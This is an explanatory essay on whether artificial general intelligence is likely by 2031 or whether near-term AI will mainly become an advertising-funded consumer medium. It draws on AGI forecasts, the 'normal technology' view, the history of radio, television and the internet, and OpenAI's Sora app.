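# Is artificial general intelligence imminent, or will near-term AI mainly be a new consumer medium like the internet?

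## The two expectations and how evidence can tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as skilled people do. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the question of when AGI might arrive has spread from a small research community to company plans, government policy and the financial press. Some people who build AI systems and some independent forecasters expect it within a few years. Others expect the AI of the next few years to resemble the consumer internet, where people look things up, pass the time and find company. They see the same companies developing a familiar business of free or cheap apps and endless generated text and video, paid for by advertising.

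"Imminent" can reasonably mean by the end of 2031, about five years away, and "near-term" can cover the same period. The choice between the two expectations matters for policy. A government that expects AGI by 2031 has to think now about mass changes in employment and about who will control the systems, while one that expects a new medium faces familiar problems, such as addictive design and markets that a few companies dominate.

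### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large AI companies, traces it to a reaction against expert systems, which applied hand-written rules within one narrow field. A general intelligence would work across many fields. Companies such as OpenAI adopted the term in the 2010s, and its meaning has since become less precise. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the science writer George Musser distinguishes the range of things a system can attempt from how well it does them, two properties that current usage conflates. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, wrote clumsily but could attempt almost anything a person could put into words.

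People who judge AGI only by the range of tasks a system can handle can argue that it had arrived by 2023, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University did in an essay that year. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, wants a system that learns better than a person while reading far less, and today's models don't meet that standard. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with its Astra model. Whether it was right depends partly on the definition of AGI.

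Published definitions of AGI differ widely in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires AI to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's founding charter requires systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, requires AI to be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could match the median person on most tasks and still be worse at law than any practising lawyer, because the median person is not a lawyer. The definition that opens this section, with its "skilled people" and "nearly all", is stricter than DeepMind's but less strict than the AI Futures Project's. It also leaves out physical work. Other things equal, forecasts should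 give an earlier date for median-level AI than for AGI as defined here, and a later date for AI that matches top experts.

The AI Now Institute cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can produce $100 billion in profits. Because this definition doesn't depend on ability, an entertainment app with enough users and advertising could meet it. The definition is therefore useless for telling the two expectations apart.

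Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent put even odds on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. The review attributes part of this 69-year gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but it also lists the gap among the survey's framing effects. The framing explanation deserves weight because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at every task should not need seven more decades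 to outperform them at every job. The researchers were probably giving two loosely connected guesses, and neither date is precise enough to settle by itself whether AGI is imminent.

### What counts as a consumer medium

A consumer medium has three defining features. Its main users are individuals rather than firms or governments. Its main product is content and conversation for information, entertainment, advice or companionship. Its revenue comes from advertising or from subscriptions that cost roughly what a household spends on a streaming service. Broadcast television has all three. Electricity lacks the second, and accounting software lacks the first two.

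Comparing AI to the internet is ambiguous because the internet is both business infrastructure and a consumer medium. Banks, warehouses and airlines run on it, and that part of its history resembles the spread of electricity. People who expect AI to resemble the internet usually mean the consumer medium of search engines, social networks and video sites.

All three features come in degrees, and they can support different conclusions. A company might have a billion people using its chatbot for free but get most of its income from a few thousand businesses. That company runs a consumer medium if we count users or hours of use, but sells business software if we count revenue. Anyone who claims that AI "is mainly" one or the other has to say which measure they are using.

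### Who expects what

Some of the best-known advocates of early AGI founded AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five in June. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper, gives his definition as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is a lower bar. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own improved successors by 2028. The AI Now Institute objects that the promise of AGI is central to how such companies raise money. That is a reason to discount their leaders' confidence, though it does not show that the dates are wrong.

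The AI Futures Project has no AI product to sell, and its dates are just as early. Its main milestone on the way to AGI is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with him, report that his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The group's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so the dates are early for anyone who expects such a slowdown.

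Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, holds the consumer-medium expectation most explicitly. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* (2025), he takes OpenAI's launch of a video app as a sign that the company no longer expects its technology to remake the economy all at once. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *Everything Is Television* (2025), counts AI video feeds among the media that are turning into television. Griffin (2025), in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, complains that the companies promised human-level intelligence and delivered "slop" (mass-produced AI content). Read (2025), in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, sees people's emotional attachment to chatbots as continuing a business model the technology industry has used for almost two decades.

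These writers share an attitude more than a set of claims. Newport infers what the technology can do from what a company sells. Thompson writes about the form that media take, and he could be right about that even if AGI arrives. He has not ruled out AGI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises the case against imminent superintelligence and then asks what follows if it is wrong.

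The case he praises is the normal technology view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. They regard AI as important but expect it to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their essay, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two compare their position with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is largely about speed. They also disagree with the consumer-medium expectation, because they think AI's uses in paid work will matter a great deal.

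### Two questions inside one dispute

People who argue over whether AGI is imminent or AI is "just" a new medium are usually arguing about two questions at once. The first is how capable AI will become by 2031. The second is what people will mostly use it for and who will pay. Answering one leaves the other largely open.

Sarma and colleagues draw a related distinction between capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists once some system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products include it. Transformation begins when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between countries. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. Genewein and colleagues go further and allow that AGI itself might be a normal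 technology, with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

| | People mostly know and fund AI as a consumer medium | Employers mostly fund AI, as a tool or as a substitute for staff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI by the end of 2031** | AGI does expert work inside a few laboratories and firms, while most people meet AI as entertainment, company and advertising | AGI moves quickly into offices, and firms buy it much as they now hire people |
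| **No AGI by the end of 2031** | Chat, search and generated video, with advertising alongside: the consumer-medium expectation | Useful software that spreads trade by trade, with people in charge: the normal technology view |

The top-left combination is quite possible but gets little attention. A company might keep its strongest system private for legal or strategic reasons, or because running it costs too much to give away. Most people also have no daily use for an expert in protein chemistry. Meanwhile, a mass-market app brings in money that can pay for the research. AGI would then have arrived even though nearly everything the public saw of AI fit the consumer-medium expectation.

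A finding about products or users is direct evidence about whether people use and pay for AI. It is evidence about capability only indirectly, to the extent that a company close to AGI would have behaved differently. Much of the disagreement between Newport and his critics is about how differently such a company would behave.

### Weighing a finding

A finding supports one expectation over another when it is more probable if the one is true than if the other is. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: the probability of the finding under one expectation, divided by its probability under the other. It combines with a person's earlier opinion by a simple rule:

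new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of its rival.

Suppose a gardener loses some lettuces overnight and suspects either rabbits or slugs. From past summers, she thinks slugs are three times as likely, so her odds on rabbits are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. In the morning she finds the stems cut off cleanly. She estimates she would see this 60% of the time if rabbits were to blame and 10% if slugs were. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Multiplying her earlier odds of 1/3 by 6 gives 2, so her odds on rabbits are now 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

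Then she notices there is no slime on the path. If rabbits were to blame, she would expect a clean path 90% of the time. But the night was dry, so she would expect one 75% of the time even if slugs were to blame. The ratio is only 1.2, which raises the odds of rabbits to 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71%. A fact that fits one theory very well is weak evidence for it if it fits the rival theory nearly as well.

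The gardener can make two other mistakes. One is to multiply by six again when her neighbour shows her a photograph of the same cut stems, which is not new evidence. The other is to consider only rabbits and slugs. If pigeons cut stems cleanly even more often than rabbits do, the stems still favour rabbits over slugs, but they favour pigeons over both.

Heavy investment and a fast-growing number of users fit both early AGI and a successful new medium, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A company's revenue and its share price may both reflect the same wave of enthusiasm, so counting them as two independent findings could overstate the evidence. A finding that AI is very useful at work is evidence against it being merely an entertainment medium, but gives little support to AGI by 2031, because it also fits the normal technology view. Two readers who agree on every likelihood ratio can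 still reach different conclusions if they started with different odds.

### What each expectation predicts

The most informative findings are likely under one expectation and unlikely under the others. Sarma and colleagues propose that forecasts putting AGI far off need revision if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The AI Futures Project tracks the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies and the revenue of the leading AI developer for a similar purpose. Kokotajlo's median guess is that the speed-up will be about twentyfold when the automated coder arrives.

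AI capabilities have to be developed and then deployed before they can change national statistics, so even someone who expects AGI in 2030 need not expect unusual productivity growth in 2026. Its absence would be much stronger evidence against imminent AGI in 2032 than in 2026. Interest rates could react sooner, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and a firm that expects a boom wants to borrow to invest in it. Both push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. But this happens only if investors expect the boom, so low rates might mean either that AGI is far off or that investors do not see it coming.

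The table gives the predictions through 2031. An "agent" is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. "Compute" is the computing power companies use to train AI models, experiment on them and run them for users.

| Kind of evidence | AGI by the end of 2031 | Normal technology view | Consumer medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Agents for long and difficult work get most of the effort and compute; companies may keep their best models for their own research | Tools fit into existing software, one trade at a time, and people check the output | Feeds, companions, search and shopping compete for attention |
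| Revenue | Firms pay sums comparable with wages, and revenue keeps multiplying | Business contracts grow steadily, at software prices | Advertising and small subscriptions supply most of the income |
| Usage | People and firms hand over whole tasks, then whole projects | People get help with parts of their jobs, much more in some trades than in others | Information, entertainment, advice and company outside work take up most of the use |
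| Tests | AI completes ever longer and more varied tasks, including unfamiliar ones, until few gaps remain | Scores rise, but success on tests carries over poorly to real jobs | Text, images and video improve; progress on long independent work stalls |
| Research speed | AI shortens the time between advances in AI by a growing factor | Coding gets faster, while experiments and human judgement hold the overall pace near its trend | AI has little effect on the pace of AI research |
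| Productivity | Little change at first, then growth well beyond recent experience | Gains build up over decades | Measured gains stay small, because much of the value is consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay |
| Interest rates | Long-term real rates rise strongly once investors expect AGI | Rates rise slightly, if at all | AI's effect on future growth leaves rates about where they were |

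## What earlier media and the internet suggest

A forecaster needs starting odds before looking at evidence about current AI, and most people take theirs from history. Earlier technologies offer a base rate (how often something happened in similar cases) and sometimes a mechanism (a cause that worked before and may work again). The consumer-medium expectation rests mainly on a mechanism: free entertainment attracts a large audience, and advertisers pay to reach it. The normal technology view also rests on a base rate, because electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change how people work.

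### How advertising came to pay for media

Radio began without advertising. Many of the first American stations, in the early 1920s, belonged to manufacturers, shops and newspapers, which used programmes to sell radio sets or promote themselves. In August 1922 the telephone company AT&T sold time on its New York station to a property firm with apartments to let in Queens. Herbert Hoover, then the US commerce secretary, said that year that it was inconceivable to let radio drown in "advertising chatter". By the 1930s advertisers paid for most of the popular programmes on the national networks and often produced them.

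Television carried advertising as soon as US regulators allowed it. On 1 July 1941, the first day of commercial television, NBC's New York station showed an advertisement for Bulova watches before a baseball game. Advertising took a few years to reach the web. The US government network that carried much of the early internet's traffic restricted commercial use until the mid-1990s, and the magazine site HotWired ran some of the first banner advertisements in October 1994. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned in an academic paper that search engines funded by advertising would favour the advertisers. Google began selling advertisements beside its search results two years later, and by 2004 advertising brought in nearly all of its revenue.

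The economics were similar each time. Serving one more listener costs a broadcaster nothing, and an early radio station could not exclude people who did not pay. A free service also reaches more people than a priced one, so it has more attention to sell to advertisers. Governments and companies can still choose other ways to fund a medium. Britain funded the BBC with a licence fee from 1922 and had no commercial television until 1955. Netflix built a mass audience on subscriptions.

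AI fits this pattern only in part. Every chatbot answer uses compute, so each extra user costs the company money, and heavy users cost more than light ones. An AI company can also sell work to employers, whereas a radio station had little to sell except access to its audience. This history is a good reason to expect advertising in free AI products, but it is almost no help in judging how capable AI will be by 2031.

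### What people expected of the internet

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and mocked the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July.

The enthusiasts were also wrong about much of what the internet would do, though they were right that it would be important. In a 1995 essay that Thompson quotes, the novelist Jonathan Franzen summarised their hopes that interactive media would return power to the people, computers would teach the children whom television had failed, and "bottom-up networks" would reunite an isolated society. Thompson replies that digital media became "super-television", with more video and more time spent alone at home, though he does not think the internet is the only cause of that isolation.

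A third forecast is easier to check. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

### The internet's economic record

The economist Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) puts growth in US labour productivity, the value of output per hour worked, at 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. Ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 14% higher. This large gain makes Krugman's forecast look poor, but the internet was only one of its causes. Chips and computers were also rapidly getting cheaper and better, and retailers and wholesalers were reorganising around information technology.

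The internet's effect on productivity was largely separate from its rise as a consumer medium. The measured gains came while businesses were installing computers and networks. The internet became a mass entertainment medium mostly after that productivity boom had ended, with YouTube opening in 2005 and the iPhone going on sale in 2007. If AI repeats the internet's record as business infrastructure, annual growth would be roughly one percentage point higher for a decade and then return to its old rate. People who expect AGI to transform the economy expect a much larger increase.

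Productivity statistics miss most of the value of free products. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure that value in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019). They asked American Facebook users whether they would give up the service for a month in return for a sum of money, which varied from person to person. To encourage honest answers, they said they would carry out the choice of one participant in every 200. The share who accepted each sum showed how much users valued the service. In 2016 the median user wanted about $48 for the month, or more than $570 a year. Facebook's revenue that year was about $62 per user in the United States and Canada.

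The researchers asked hypothetical questions about whole categories of product, because it is hard to check that a person has stopped using every search engine. The median answers in 2017 were $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps. These add up to almost the median American's income that year, so they are a poor guide to what people would actually pay. People can demand more money to give something up than they could afford to spend on it.

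The value people place on free online products can also reflect habit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Participants became slightly happier and afterwards valued Facebook less. Even if such valuations are heavily discounted, the surplus from free online products is large. AI could therefore be worth a great deal to its users while adding little to measured productivity.

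### Everything is television

In *Everything Is Television*, Thompson argues from the history of media that every medium eventually becomes a continuous flow of video. He takes the word "flow" from the critic Raymond Williams, who in 1974 contrasted television's unbroken stream with self-contained works such as books and plays. TikTok fits this description of television better than a television channel does, because no single video on it matters much.

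Thompson's best evidence comes from a legal brief that Meta filed in August 2025, when the US Federal Trade Commission was accusing it of monopolising social networking. Meta reported that content from friends took up only 17% of the time people spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. People spent most of the rest watching video, increasingly from strangers. Meta had a motive to play down the social side of its business, but the figures are specific and describe its own products. Thompson also cites podcasts, which began as radio for the internet. More than half of the world's top shows now release video versions.

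His third example is the AI video apps Sora and Vibes. Thompson expects most people to watch videos on them rather than make them, as they do elsewhere, although some analysts predicted that such apps would make everyone a creator. On YouTube, 4% of videos receive 94% of the views.

Newport, in *Why is the Internet Becoming TV?*, attributes the convergence to money, citing a projection that online video and traditional television will together bring in $1 trillion a year by 2030. He doubts that all media are converging, since the book and film industries continue in their old formats. If Newport is right about the cause, how strongly AI companies are drawn to video depends on what else they can sell. A company that could sell the work of a competent accountant or engineer would have a larger market than television's.

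Thompson's examples are also all products that compete for people's spare time. Email, online maps and internet banking have existed for decades without becoming like television. His argument makes it likely that AI entertainment will be endless video, but gives no reason to think that AI will mainly be entertainment.

### Why the normal technology view expects decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead take their precedents from general-purpose technologies, which firms throughout the economy can use. They separate the stages between a discovery and its effects. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and new kinds of organisation. Each stage has its own speed limit,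 so faster invention doesn't make the later stages equally fast.

Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which saved little. The gains came when they realised that electricity could go wherever they needed it, and laid out the whole factory around the production line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

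Safety is one limit on how fast AI can be developed and put to use. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor would do to treat sepsis. This helped it identify sepsis in past records, but in a real ward the information came too late to be useful. Errors like this are hard to find without slow trials in real conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that safety also limits how fast AI can learn from experience. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because nobody could safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

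*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, restates the argument for much stronger AI. Narayanan calls the last stage "adaptation", says it takes decades, and thinks it has barely begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) treats that profession as the test case because AI's abilities are most advanced there. In the keynote, Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software that somebody can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work.

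If coding is a third of a job and AI makes it ten times faster without changing the rest, the job takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7 of its former time, so the worker is about 1.4 times as productive. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.5. This result depends on AI not speeding up the other two thirds, an assumption that people who expect AGI reject.

### Three replies from the speed and nature of AI

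The most common reply is that people took up AI much faster than earlier technologies. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, while chatbots are free to try, and that most of these people used AI rarely. It accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are over two years old, but trying a tool is still different from relying on it.

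Another difference is that chatbots don't depend on network effects. A social network is worth little until your friends join, so it grows slowly at first, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* uses this to criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook and Instagram. The comparison is weak evidence of whether people changed how they work. But the same difference also weakens the analogy between AI and the internet.

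The *Guide* gives an example of how fast AI use can change. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks a model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Much of the problem had been the menu for choosing a model, rather than users' habits. Some of the delay in adopting AI may disappear as easily, though organizations such as hospitals will take longer to redesign.

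The most serious reply is that AI can do work, including work on AI. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets". An AI that could design its own successor might improve at an unprecedented pace. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, reports a related suggestion that an AI superhuman at coding might acquire general planning and organising skills that carry over to other work, with little need for feedback from each new field.

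Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but thinks the phrase covers very different things. At one extreme, a system tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that help, a process researchers have automated for years. At the other, a system replaces the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. Even then, he argues, a new medicine would need clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years. He says his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement.

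This argument is good for medicine but weaker for office work. In every earlier case, people had to do the adapting, with engineers redesigning factories and managers retraining staff. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work could do much of that too. Regulation, trials and public consent would still take time, but a new firm with few employees and no old procedures might avoid most of the delay an established firm faces.

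Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. It is therefore a forecast of AI's economic effects, and is not by itself a reason to doubt AGI by 2031.

### AI as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know. They reject both the comparison with electricity and the talk of AGI. Their clearest example is market prices. A baker who sees the price of flour rise doesn't need to know about a drought abroad or a strike at the docks, because the price summarizes their effects without the detail. A language model similarly compresses a vast amount of human writing into something people can search, combine and rework.

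On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and the chatbot's apparent personality is an illusion like those storytellers have always created. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

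AI could still matter far more than television does without ever becoming AGI. Farrell and colleagues credit eighteenth-century advances in print with an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They also expect a familiar conflict over money, because the people who produce information want a good price for it and the companies that distribute it want it cheap. Earlier societies responded to print and banking with new institutions, including libel law and deposit insurance.

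The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the source of a model's knowledge limits what the model can do. People also learn most of what they know from others, and some of them still discover things. Since about 2024, AI companies have trained models by trial and error on mathematical and programming problems with checkable answers, which gives the models feedback that no human wrote down. Narayanan, who thinks that AI is far less creative than people, allows that its work on problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős may include a few counterexamples. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an intelligent agent. Their description fits the language models of 2023 well, but it is weak evidence about systems that may exist in 2031.

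In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi place AI within a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago, and they think its consequences are impossible to predict. As an example of what a confident prediction can do, they describe a conversation shortly after Donald Trump's second election victory. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project, whether dismissing large numbers of expert staff would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

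### How far a forecaster can carry a trend or an analogy

Confident forecasts of this kind are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins its history of them with the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams extrapolated a general law of accelerating progress from the doubling of coal output. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

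The usual objection to such forecasts is that growth levels off. A quantity that follows an S-curve grows at a rate of r × (1 − N/K), where r is its initial growth rate, N its present level and K its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing at 90% of its initial rate, so a forecaster with noisy data can easily mistake it for a quantity that will keep growing exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a new one always takes over and keeps overall progress exponential.

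Fisher and Severini are equally critical of the sceptics. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. He missed by 20 points even though a percentage cannot exceed 100. Nobody knows the ceiling for AI's abilities, or whether there is one that matters. Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about AI's distant future depend largely on beliefs about how history works, which technical expertise cannot settle.

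Their criticism applies most strongly to people who call AGI inevitable. Someone who gives it a 30% chance by 2031 is claiming much less, and current trends are of some use over so short a period. The criticism also applies to anyone who is sure that adaptation to AI must take decades.

Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to transform work. For a forecaster who knows only that, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives an 80% chance that the next such technology will be slow too. The rule adds one to the number of slow cases and two to the total, which gives (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2). This is a sensible starting estimate, and it leaves a 20% chance of faster change. But it is an estimate of the speed of economic change, not of the chance that nobody builds AGI by 2031, because none of the three technologies was an attempt to build a general intelligence.

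The rule also assumes that AI belongs with the other three. The *Guide* denies sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and says only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. That is reasonable until AI turns out to differ in a way that affects the outcome. The difference most likely to do so is AI's ability to take over the research that improves it. Evidence on that has to come from the AI laboratories, because no earlier technology could do research.

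## What AI companies choose to build

The people who run AI companies see new systems months before the public does, so their choice of products may reveal what they expect. But the launch and closure of OpenAI's video app, Sora, are weak evidence of whether the company believes AGI is near. When the app launched in autumn 2025, several critics concluded that OpenAI had stopped believing this. Six months later the company announced that it was closing the app and needed the compute for other work, which by the critics' reasoning should count as a sign of renewed belief.

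### Newport's argument

Sora showed short AI-generated videos in an endless feed like TikTok's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that autumn that ChatGPT might soon offer erotica to adults. In his October 2025 essay, Newport set these plans beside Altman's earlier claims. Altman had compared the release of the GPT-5 model to the first test of an atomic bomb, and in 2021 he had written that software would do more and more of the work that people now do. Newport's argument runs roughly as follows:

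1. OpenAI is building a feed of AI videos and considering erotica, in order to make money from advertising and subscriptions.
2. A company that expected its technology to run much of the economy soon would not do this.
3. OpenAI knows better than outsiders how powerful its technology is about to become.

*Conclusion:* OpenAI no longer expects to transform the economy soon, and it is probably right.

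Newport relies on the premise about OpenAI's superior knowledge without stating it. He writes that the company has come to "realize" that its technology isn't powerful enough, and people can only realize things that are true. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that OpenAI has changed its mind.

According to an online commenter, Hank Green, a popular American science educator on YouTube, made a similar argument that OpenAI wants to sell advertising like a social media company, and that a company close to AGI would not behave this way. It is unclear how much of this Green said. According to Pixel Envy's *Give Me a Single Reason Why Sora 2 Should Exist*, Green's video on the subject makes a different complaint, that "the friction matters" when people make things.

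### The rise and fall of Sora

Meta added the Vibes feed to its Meta AI app in September 2025, and OpenAI launched Sora a few days later. Sora's main novelty was the "cameo", a short video that users recorded of themselves so that they and any friends they chose could put their likeness into new clips. In *Can OpenAI build a social network?*, Read credits Sora's early lead over Vibes to cameos and to OpenAI's loose rules about what people could generate.

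Sora passed a million downloads in less than five days and reached the top of the US App Store. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reports that it was far ahead of Vibes in the first week's charts. Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that more than 30% of active users made videos in the first few days, whereas an old rule of thumb for online media is that 1% of users create. This is some evidence against Thompson's expectation that most people would only watch, but it came from the keenest users in their first week.

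Enthusiasm for Sora faded within months. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures of 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. By then the app had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States. According to The Decoder, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the app had fallen from about a million users to about 500,000 while costing OpenAI around $1 million a day. That is about $2 a day, or $730 a year, for each remaining user. Facebook earned roughly a twelfth of that per North American user in 2016, so even a very good advertising business would not have come close to covering the cost.

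In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal used stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of a cash licence fee. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, and the two companies wound down their partnership. Disney never made the investment. The Sora app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the date when other companies' software would lose access to the model.

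Meta was still developing Vibes after the strongest months of its rival, Sora, had passed. In February 2026 it was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). The test began in Brazil and Mexico, and Meta cited "strong early traction", as Social Media Today reports. How Vibes has done since is unclear. Meta is still making consumer apps, and Hutchinson's *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (2026) describes the latest, a guide to local events. But Meta's conduct is a poor test of Newport's argument, because the company has relied on feeds and advertising for most of its history and would probably have launched Vibes whatever it expected of AI.

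### Why OpenAI closed it

According to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson cited growing demand for compute and said the Sora research team would work on simulating the physical world to help develop robots.

Altman gave a grander reason in an interview after the announcement, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He said OpenAI had to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies" because something very important was about to happen with the next generation of models. He compared this to OpenAI's earlier decision to stop work on robotics and other projects to concentrate on the language model GPT-3.

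In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman made a more technical case to Kantrowitz. He said the company had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and didn't have enough compute even for those. Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, so work on one did little to improve the other. OpenAI kept its popular image generator, which is just as much a consumer product, because it uses the same architecture as GPT.

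OpenAI wanted the compute freed by the closure for coding and business products built on a forthcoming model, code-named Spud, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tangermann's *Slopped Out*. It was under pressure from Anthropic, whose coding tools were winning customers. The week before, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, had told staff to drop "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. In the *Journal*'s account, much of the compute moved from one group of customers to another, although Altman's phrase about automated researchers suggests that it went towards building AGI. A company that held the normal technology view would also prefer selling coding tools to losing money on funny videos. The closure is therefore evidence against OpenAI becoming mainly a consumer medium, but much weaker evidence that AGI is imminent.

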